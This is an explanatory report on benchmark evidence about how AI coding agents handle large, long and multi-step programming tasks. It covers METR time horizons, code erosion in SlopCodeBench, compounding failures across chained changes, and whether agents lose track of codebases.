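*SWE-Bench Mobile* shows a steeper fall over a smaller range of sizes. Its 50 tasks come from the iPhone app, about 500,000 lines of code, of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Agents succeeded on 18% of tasks that required changes to one or two files, but on only 2% of those that required seven or more. Success also fell with the number of lines, from 20% below 50 lines to 3% above 200.

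Scores also differed between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on six of 50 tasks (12%) in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and on one (2%) in the open-source OpenCode. If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in nine. RoadmapBench found almost no harness effect for its two strongest models, so the sixfold difference is weak evidence about harnesses in general.

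The benchmark's grading also makes its results by task size hard to interpret. The tests inspect the text of the patch and never run the app, so they can reject working code that is written in an unexpected way. 54% of the failures involved a missing feature flag, a switch that lets the company turn a new feature on for only some users. An agent that doesn't know the company's practice could fail a two-file task for this reason as easily as a ten-file task. Xiaohongshu's developers could probably prevent many of these failures with a written instruction to add the flag, but the instruction wouldn't make large changes easier.

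### Measuring size in human working time

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon on that basis. Counting lines instead would rank a thousand lines of routine code as harder than a subtle three-line fix.

METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gives the tasks to the model. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

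odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which the odds of success are 1 to 1), and k sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of t divides the odds by 2ᵏ.

We can calculate k from the 50% horizon and the horizon at one other success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so k is about 0.8. Doubling a task's length therefore cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

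This curve is flatter than the chained-step formula implies. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, not 25. It would also complete only 5% of ten-hour tasks, while the fitted curve gives 23%. GPT-5 failed more short tasks and passed more long ones than it would have with a constant error rate, which again suggests that tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty.

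METR (2026) calculated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

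METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people that long, so a few different results could have moved the estimate by many hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and estimates the time for tasks where nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to see how much this matters. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. METR's evidence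 is therefore much better for the speed of progress than for the length of task that any one model can handle.

### What about 95% or 99% reliability?

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. A developer who wants to hand over a task and rarely worry about it needs to know the horizon at 95% or 99% success, which METR's curve can provide in principle. The table applies the curve to GPT-5 and compares it with a constant error rate. The last column takes a 27-hour horizon and assumes, for illustration, that success falls as steeply with task length as it did for GPT-5.

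| Success rate | GPT-5, METR's curve | GPT-5, constant error rate | 27-hour horizon, GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 27 h |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 4.9 h |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 1.8 h |
| 95% | 4 min | 10 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min | 6 min |

On these figures, a model that completes a 27-hour task half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about six minutes. The figures in the bottom rows are little better than guesses, but the tasks an agent can do reliably are still far shorter than its headline horizon.

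Estimates of the 99% horizon are uncertain, partly because the slope comes from a single 2025 model on METR's older tasks, and newer models may have a steeper or flatter curve. Also, 1% of a 228-task suite is about two tasks, so one faulty test could affect the estimate more than a real difference in skill. Finally, the logistic curve always approaches 100% success on very short tasks. A model that fails 2% of even the easiest tasks, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands what the user wants, has no 99% horizon, but the curve would still give it one.

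The curve also fits poorly in the range where several of these answers fall. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. A model's success rate may therefore be little better on 4-minute tasks than on 25-minute ones, and breaking a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may not make each piece much more likely to succeed than the whole job. The result also means that extending models' horizons from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

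Agents look less reliable in data from actual work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate. This implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes.

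Naam's ratio probably exaggerates the gap. He extrapolated his 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success from a general index of model capability, while METR's 27-hour horizon, published two months later, is for 50% success. With GPT-5's slope, METR's figure implies about five hours at 80%. That is still 25 times as long as 12 minutes, so the disagreement remains even on assumptions more favourable to METR.

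Part of the explanation is that METR needs tasks that a program can grade. Naam argues that this favours clear-cut problems over the messier work people do at work, where the goal may be vague and the necessary information may be something only a colleague knows. The standard of success matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrank sharply when maintainers rather than tests judged its patches.

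OpenAI's data also suggest that task length predicts little about success on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If they reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, success fell by 34 points as tasks became roughly fifteen times longer. The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

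### Large changes that are easy and small ones that are hard

The type of project also affected the RoadmapBench scores. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 64.3% of the upgrades to user-interface libraries and 30.6% of those to machine-learning and data libraries. The user-interface upgrades were not smaller. Of the 14, 11 came from two projects whose median upgrades changed 6,575 and 20,339 lines, both well above the benchmark's overall median. Fourteen tasks are too few for a firm conclusion about user interfaces, but the size of an upgrade clearly did not determine the result.

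The thirteen models also did worse on subtasks that created a new component than on those that fixed a bug, with average pass rates of 36% and 64%. Large upgrades often require new components, so success may fall as more lines change partly because the type of work is different.

On SWE-bench Verified, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents solve tasks less often when they need larger patches, but the correlation is −0.38, so patch size accounts for only about 14% of the variation in success. Most SWE-bench fixes are small, and a narrow range of sizes tends to weaken a correlation. Size might explain more on a benchmark like RoadmapBench, where solutions range from under 300 lines to over 30,000.

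Twelve small tasks were notable exceptions to the correlation. Each needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. Human reviewers had estimated that eight of the twelve would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and the other four less than 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared them with 25 tasks of similar size that every agent solved. The average patch was 4.75 lines for the unsolved tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

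On all twelve tasks, the best-performing agent found the file that the developers had changed, and on ten it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement, mostly because the agent treated a symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another.

A bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how this happens. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution to make it look sharp. When a program saved such a figure and loaded it again, matplotlib kept the doubled value and doubled it again, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers added three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling, but over 61 steps it edited four files in the display code to prevent the doubling entirely. Its patch was larger than the correct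 one and changed the wrong part of the program.

Some of the twelve tasks may have been unfair. Fixes for them had to pass about twice as many hidden tests as fixes for the 25 solved tasks, and OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests among the SWE-bench problems that a strong model kept failing. The agents are also somewhat old, since the best used Claude Opus 4.5. But the matplotlib failure has an understandable cause that could just as easily occur in a task of any length.

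The number of files has a mixed effect on the quality of working code. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve existing Python code without changing what it does, in 145 single-file and 43 multi-file tasks. They checked that each result preserved the program's behaviour, then measured how many more coding rules it satisfied than the original. Among the results that passed the check, OpenAI's Codex gained an average of 2.8 percentage points on single-file tasks and 2.7 on multi-file ones. Anthropic's Claude Code gained 2.4 and 2.8.

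Those averages hide a decline in the parts of the job that require more understanding of the program. When a task covered several files, Codex's improvement in the structure of the code's logic fell from 1.5 points to 0.4, and Claude Code's improvement in error handling fell from 2.4 to 0.7. Gains in documentation offset the decline for Claude Code. An agent can document files one at a time, but to handle an error properly it may need to know which other file will receive the error.

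## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code?

Agents that build a program in stages pass fewer tests at the later stages, and their code usually becomes more tangled and repetitive. The best evidence so far suggests that the later failures come mainly from building on features the agents never got working, rather than from the messy code.

*SlopCodeBench* is the most detailed study of how the code itself changes. It has 36 programming problems with 3 to 8 checkpoints each, 196 in total. The agent starts the first checkpoint with a written specification and an empty folder. It starts each later one with a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, in a fresh session with no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program must do when run, so the agent chooses the code's structure and has to build on it at later checkpoints.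 The agent never sees the tests.

A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes every test so far, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier checkpoints' tests. Its name is slightly misleading, because the agent is still working on its own old code. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

### Erosion and verbosity

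Structural erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds about one more. *SlopCodeBench* combines this with the function's length in source lines:

mass = CC × √lines

erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

The square root keeps length from dominating. A function four times as long as another, with the same complexity, has only twice the mass. Here is a made-up search program with three functions:

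| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_rules | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| print_match | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| find_matches | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only find_matches is above 10, so erosion is 96/128, or 0.75. If the agent removed two branches from that function, erosion would drop to zero, even though the function would be only slightly simpler. In small programs, a minor edit can therefore change the measure sharply.

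Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as needless checks for an empty list. If the rules flag 20 lines of a 100-line program, 15 lines are duplicates, and 5 lines fall in both groups, verbosity is 0.30.

### A search tool in five checkpoints

One of the problems, code_search, shows how an early shortcut becomes expensive. The first checkpoint asks for a tool that searches Python files for exact text or for a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). An agent could reasonably write something like this:

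```python
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "exact":
            matches = find_exact(text, rule)
        else:
            matches = find_regex(text, rule)
        for m in matches:
            print_match("python", path, m)
```

This invented loop is short and does what the first specification asks. The next four checkpoints each run into it.

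- Checkpoint 2 adds JavaScript and C++. The loop has Python written into it in two places, so the agent must change both. This is a small repair.
- Checkpoint 3 adds patterns in which a name like $X stands for any piece of code. The program now has to parse each language into a syntax tree, and the "else" branch would mistake the new rules for regular expressions.
- Checkpoint 4 adds rules that select kinds of code, such as text strings, and rules that fix what they find. The loop prints each match immediately, but the program must now collect the matches first, because two fixes may overlap.
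- Checkpoint 5 adds Go, Rust and Java. Every place where the code treats a language specially needs three more cases.

An agent that had put each language's details behind a common interface could make most of the last change in one place. In the solution *SlopCodeBench* shows, the agent instead kept adding branches to a single function, which grew to 117 lines. The function checks the kind of rule near the top and again further down.

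In the project's first release post, *slop code bench*, nearly every run of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 on this problem passed the first two checkpoints, but none passed a later one. The models' early shortcuts may have contributed to the later failures, but the third checkpoint is also much harder than the first two, and an agent starting with perfect code might have failed it too.

### What happened across all 36 problems

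*SlopCodeBench* covers 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5. None solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Its isolated score was 28.1% and its core score was 66.8%.

Results got worse as the problems went on. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the highest complexity of any function in a program rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

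An extreme case is the main() function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for forge, a command-line tool for managing resources. Over eight checkpoints, it grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its mass increased about eighteenfold. The first version used Python's standard library to read the command line. The agent later replaced this with its own loop, adding two nearly identical branches for each new option, such as one for "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". It never moved the shared logic into a helper.

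Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying, as the agents kept writing new versions of code they already had. Duplication rose by 96% over a run. The density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%, so the agents' line-by-line habits hardly changed.

### Do human projects decay in the same way?

Human projects also get worse by these measures, but they start out better and decline more slowly. The comparison covers up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each of 473 open-source Python repositories.

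| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The difference in erosion level between the agents' code and the GitHub repositories is fairly convincing. The fame and staffing of the projects don't explain it, since hobby repositories with under 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33, close to the 0.37 for repositories with over 10,000 stars.

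The difference in speed is harder to interpret. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small new program, which can change a ratio a lot, whereas one more edit to a large, mature project barely changes it. The verbosity rules may also favour humans, because the researchers based them partly on wasteful code they observed and on complaints on social media. A high score does not always mean neglect. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the agents, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

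### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt tells the agent to satisfy the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do," which gives the agent little reason to tidy its code. *SlopCodeBench* therefore also tests two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary defensive checks. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor (reorganise the code without changing what it does).

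| Model | Erosion: standard | Anti-slop | Plan-first | Strict score: standard | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The one exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

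Cleaner code did not lead to more strictly solved checkpoints. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer with the anti-slop prompt, although chance may explain part of the difference, since one early mistake can cause an agent to fail several checkpoints. The instruction to drop defensive checks may also have led agents to leave out the bad-input handling that the hidden tests checked.

Human teams set aside time for refactoring, but no agent in the experiment got a checkpoint just for that. The plan-first prompt mentions refactoring as the last of four steps, when the agent also has a new feature to deliver. A developer who asked for a clean-up every second or third checkpoint might get a different result.

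### Newer models are sometimes tidier

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had results for several newer models in November 2026. These are some of its rows, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
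| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.789 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.658 | 0.376 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |

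The best strict score has barely risen, from 29 checkpoints solved by GPT-5.5 to 32 by GPT-6 Astra. Code quality has changed more, though not always for the better. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average of 0.19. Claude Fable 5.1 has less erosion than most models but more than the human average of 0.34, and GPT-6 Sol has the most of any entry. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.700 to 0.495, but its strict score did not improve.

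The leaderboard could mislead readers in two ways. Its lowest erosion score, 0.280 for GPT-5.4, matches the result of the paper's anti-slop run, but Snorkel AI does not label it as an anti-slop result. The verbosity breakdown also lists 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as flagged, but the total, which should include those lines, is 15.8%. The totals are probably correct, since GPT-5.5's total matches the one in the paper.

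### How much of the low score is decay?

Strict scoring makes the agents look worse than they are. An agent that makes a mistake at the second of eight checkpoints will also fail the next six, however good its later work is, unless it happens to fix the mistake. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints but failed 30 of those checkpoints because of an older test.

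In many of the problems, the agent also fails before it has any old code to extend, so code decay can't explain those failures. GPT-5.5 strictly solved at least one checkpoint in only half of the 36 problems. In the other half, it must have failed the first checkpoint, when it was starting from an empty folder.

The core scores show that agents usually deliver the main feature. But agents tend to fail the more exhaustive hidden tests, which require them to work out edge cases from the specification. The researchers reviewed every problem and concluded that it was solvable in principle, but they report no score for a human programmer, so we don't know how many of these failures a skilled person would avoid.

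The core rate, which leaves out the older tests, still fell by 29 points over the course of a problem. Either the agents' own code was holding them back or the later checkpoints were harder. *SlopCodeBench* doesn't show which, because it doesn't compare runs of the same task starting from the agent's code and from good code.

### Chains of real project changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, groups related commits from the histories of seven open-source projects in five languages into 98 milestones and compares agents in two settings. In one, the agent starts each milestone from the developers' code. In the other, it works through a project's milestones in order and builds on whatever it has written so far.

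The models scored over 80% when they worked on milestones separately, but when they had to keep building on their own code, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% on continuous work. Both settings used the same milestones, so milestone difficulty cannot explain the drop.

The size of the drop depends partly on the scoring. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks:

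precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and about 6,200 that must keep passing. Suppose an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 50 (0.8%) of the others. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 18/68 (26%), so its score is 42%. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the requested features are missing. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 55–56%, depending on the harness.

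Recall and precision also behaved differently as the projects went on. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but the cumulative precision score levelled off as regressions piled up. Deng and colleagues traced broken tests through the later milestones of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and found that inherited faults accounted for a growing share of the problems. Some bugs stopped later tests from running at all. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

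*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 13 agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. The agent keeps both its code and its session, so it can still draw on the earlier conversation. One of the two main measures gives the agent four attempts to keep a program working throughout, while the other gives it a single attempt at one round, starting from a reference solution. Another benchmark, SWE-STEPS, tests agents on sequences of pull requests in Python projects. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) note in *Multi-step SWE* that performance fell in both studies as work accumulated.

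A benchmark published in November 2026 shows that long chains of steps remain hard for newer models. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a large request with a time budget of two to four hours, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result of the nine models, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing only 18.5% of the tasks.

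Across all the models, an agent passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This gap could arise because failures spread to later steps, or merely because they cluster in certain tasks, as they seem to on RoadmapBench. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each step on 40% of its tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. Even if no step affected the next, the model would pass 74% of steps after a success, 14% after a failure, and 35% overall, which matches the real average. Zeng and colleagues leave a comparison with steps run from correct code to future work.

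### Does messy code cause the later failures?

Erosion itself is a very poor predictor of failure. In *SlopCodeBench*, its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint is −0.018, and changing the cutoff from 10 to 8 or 12 makes little difference. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint is 0.167, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost. The number of lines predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost. The leaderboard is consistent with this, since GPT-6 Sol has both the highest erosion and the second-highest strict score.

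Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, with the same instructions and hidden tests. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

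Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. If all the earlier tests had to pass too, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Pan and colleagues then separated the cases in which the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test from those in which it passed them all:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
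|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success means passing the new tests and all the earlier ones. The 1.9% success rate is low partly by definition, because an agent that ignores an inherited fault fails automatically. But inherited faults also interfered with the new work, which agents completed 7.6 percentage points less often when the faults were present. In one example, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a file into lines. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

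When the agent's earlier code worked, building on it was no longer a disadvantage. Agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), excluding a few tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or that the researchers could not check. A large hidden penalty for agent-written code would have shown up in this comparison.

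This is good evidence about small changes, but it doesn't rule out damage that builds up over many changes. The developers' patches had a median of 17 changed lines outside the tests, and an agent had made at most two changes before the last task. Human developers had written most of the surrounding code. In *SlopCodeBench* the agent writes the whole program and may extend it seven times, so bad structure has much longer to cause problems. Pan and colleagues also found a hint that structure matters. Agents were more likely to succeed from their own code alone when their earlier change was less complex than the developers', though this came from an exploratory analysis with only 53 such successes.

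A cleaner test of erosion, which none of these studies ran, would be to refactor an agent's program late in a long run without changing its behaviour, then let the same agent continue from both versions. This would also show whether tidier code saves money even when it doesn't raise the pass rate.

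## Do models fail because they lose track of the whole codebase?

Coding agents sometimes fail because they never find the relevant code, but this explains only a minority of failures on small bug fixes. More often, a capable agent edits the right function but gets the change wrong. Finding the code is a bigger obstacle in less familiar projects and in changes that span several files.

"Losing track of the codebase" can also describe an agent that misunderstands what it has read, abandons a good solution, is misled by a long history of its own mistakes, or lacks a fact that only the project's developers know.

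### Does the agent find the right code?

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16,758 agent runs. For each run, they checked how many of the files and functions in the project developers' own patch the agent had opened, read and edited. They sorted the failed runs by the first stage at which the agent covered less than half of what it needed. The table shows two of their seven models, both running in the open-source harness SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

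| Model and benchmark | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited the wrong place | Edited the right place, but wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |

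GPT-5 missed the relevant files or functions in 11% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified and 60% of its failures on PolyBench. Kim and colleagues suggest that files are harder to find in projects that use several languages. The gap may also exist because models remember SWE-bench's popular Python projects from training.

The last column also includes some incomplete changes. The developers' patches touched an average of 2.1 functions, and an agent that edits one of two functions counts as having edited the right place. But when Kim and colleagues required 70% coverage instead of half, failures in that column were still the most common kind for the five stronger models on SWE-bench Verified.

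An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much an agent gains from knowing where to look. They reran GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified with a helper that had access to the developers' patches. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers had changed, the helper confirmed that the file was relevant. This happened in 490 of the 500 tasks, so GPT-5 nearly always opened at least one of the right files. Its success rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, so the confirmation removed about one in seven failures.

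Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, instead gave agents up to 1,000 lines of code that a search program had selected as relevant to the bug. The agents ran 18–34% fewer commands to read and search the project. Random code of the same length had no such effect, so the agents were evidently using the selected code. But on 217 fresh tasks, their success rate did not change. When Yang and colleagues told the agents exactly where to edit, success rose by an estimated 5.8 percentage points, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.065). They used open models with thinking turned off, so the findings may not carry over to the strongest agents.

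Searching matters more when the needed code is scattered. *ContextBench* (2026) deliberately favours such tasks, and its experts marked all the code a developer would need to see, including code that the fix leaves unchanged. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. GPT-5's lists covered 68% of the needed files and 61% of the needed lines, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's covered 72% and 59%. All four models tested also left out relevant code they had already looked at, which is a failure of judgement rather than search. Better search tools made little difference. With GPT-5, an agent using only basic shell commands solved 47.2% of the tasks, while four agents with more elaborate harnesses solved between 45.2% and 51.2%.

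Finding one relevant file is also much easier than finding every file that a change affects. As with the incomplete amaranth fix in *ChainSWE*, the agent working on MONAI, a medical-imaging library, edited the two files named in the bug report but missed the other three. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests this skill directly by showing a model one change and asking which other files the change affects. In a 45-sample pilot, search tools gave agents a useful start, but supplying the correct files worked much better.

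### Code that agents read but don't understand

In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated artificial programs so they could make one part of a task harder at a time. Each program is a network of small functions that call one another and perform arbitrary calculations. The model must do a routine clean-up, such as deleting unused functions or passing a new value down a chain of functions.

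The researchers made these tasks larger by increasing the number of functions to edit, irrelevant functions, steps needed to work out which code would run, or separate instructions. Each number ranged from 5 to 200, for a total of 6,840 tasks.

Eight models without tools had to read a program in the prompt and write out a corrected version. They all got worse as the tasks grew. Six agents that could run commands in GitHub Copilot's harness stayed nearly perfect in three of the four series.

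The agents succeeded because they didn't have to remember the whole program. An agent can find one function among 200 by running grep, a command that searches text. It can pass a value through 200 functions by writing a short script that makes every edit, and the script can be no longer than one for five functions. It can run the code to learn what a calculation returns. The agents made mistakes only when they had to follow up to 200 separate instructions in English, because no simple script can turn those into edits. This is good evidence against the idea that agents fail merely because a codebase is too big to remember.

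Balepur and colleagues then designed a task that is harder to hand over to a script. The agent receives two classes (bundles of related code) that are mostly equivalent but written differently. It must move the shared logic into a common parent class and leave only the real differences behind. Here is a made-up example with two lines from each class:

```python
# Class A
subtotal = 3 * price
total = subtotal + fee

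# Class B
cost = price + price + price
result = fee - cost
```

The first lines calculate the same value despite looking different, so one copy belongs in the parent. Each class must keep its own second line because the two look similar but differ in a sign.

As the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, the agents' accuracy fell sharply, but they preserved the program's behaviour in over 90% of cases. They usually erred by leaving too much code in the separate classes because they had not identified the few lines that differed. Accuracy improved most when the researchers gave equivalent variables the same names, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on names to match the code. The same weakness might contribute to the duplication in SlopCodeBench, since an agent that doesn't recognise existing logic under another name is likely to write it again.

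The agents made many more calls to read and analyse code as the classes grew, but their accuracy still fell. This experiment varied how much understanding the task required, not how much effort the agent put in, so it doesn't show whether an agent told to study the same code for longer would do better.

The evidence from ordinary bug fixes is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, success had a correlation of −0.200 with the number of calls an agent made to read and analyse code, and −0.159 with the number of lines it edited. Neither explains more than about 4% of the variation. Agents presumably read more when a task is hard, so the correlation does not mean that reading does harm.

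The twelve small tasks that all 19 agents failed in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study are more persuasive evidence, because the best agent was looking at the right file each time but usually misjudged how the parts of the program fitted together.

### Successful and failed runs on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção's pair of 32-step runs, one successful and one not, closely resembles a pair of runs on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A Django function was losing digits from very precise numbers, and the fix was one line. Both agents ran in SWE-agent and found the right file.

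Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task in 37 actions. It explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks. GPT-4 took 36 actions, but it edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

The same pattern holds across all 19 agents. Those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their steps checking also did better (0.50), although one, built on the Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking. But better models tend to have better habits, so the habits may not cause the success. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about step 9, while the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately.

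Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses had the same outcome on 93% of the tasks. Given their success rates, they would agree on only about 67% by chance. A harness affects how a model searches and what it sees, so if missing information caused most failures, the two agents should often fail on different tasks. Most of their failures therefore seem to come from the model or the task, although both harnesses may miss the same information.

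### Does the agent lose a correct solution?

An agent can also reach the right code and then make it worse. Kim and colleagues call this coherence collapse and identify two versions of it. In "confused thrashing", the agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remain in the final patch. In the other, the agent writes something close to the developers' fix and later overwrites or damages it.

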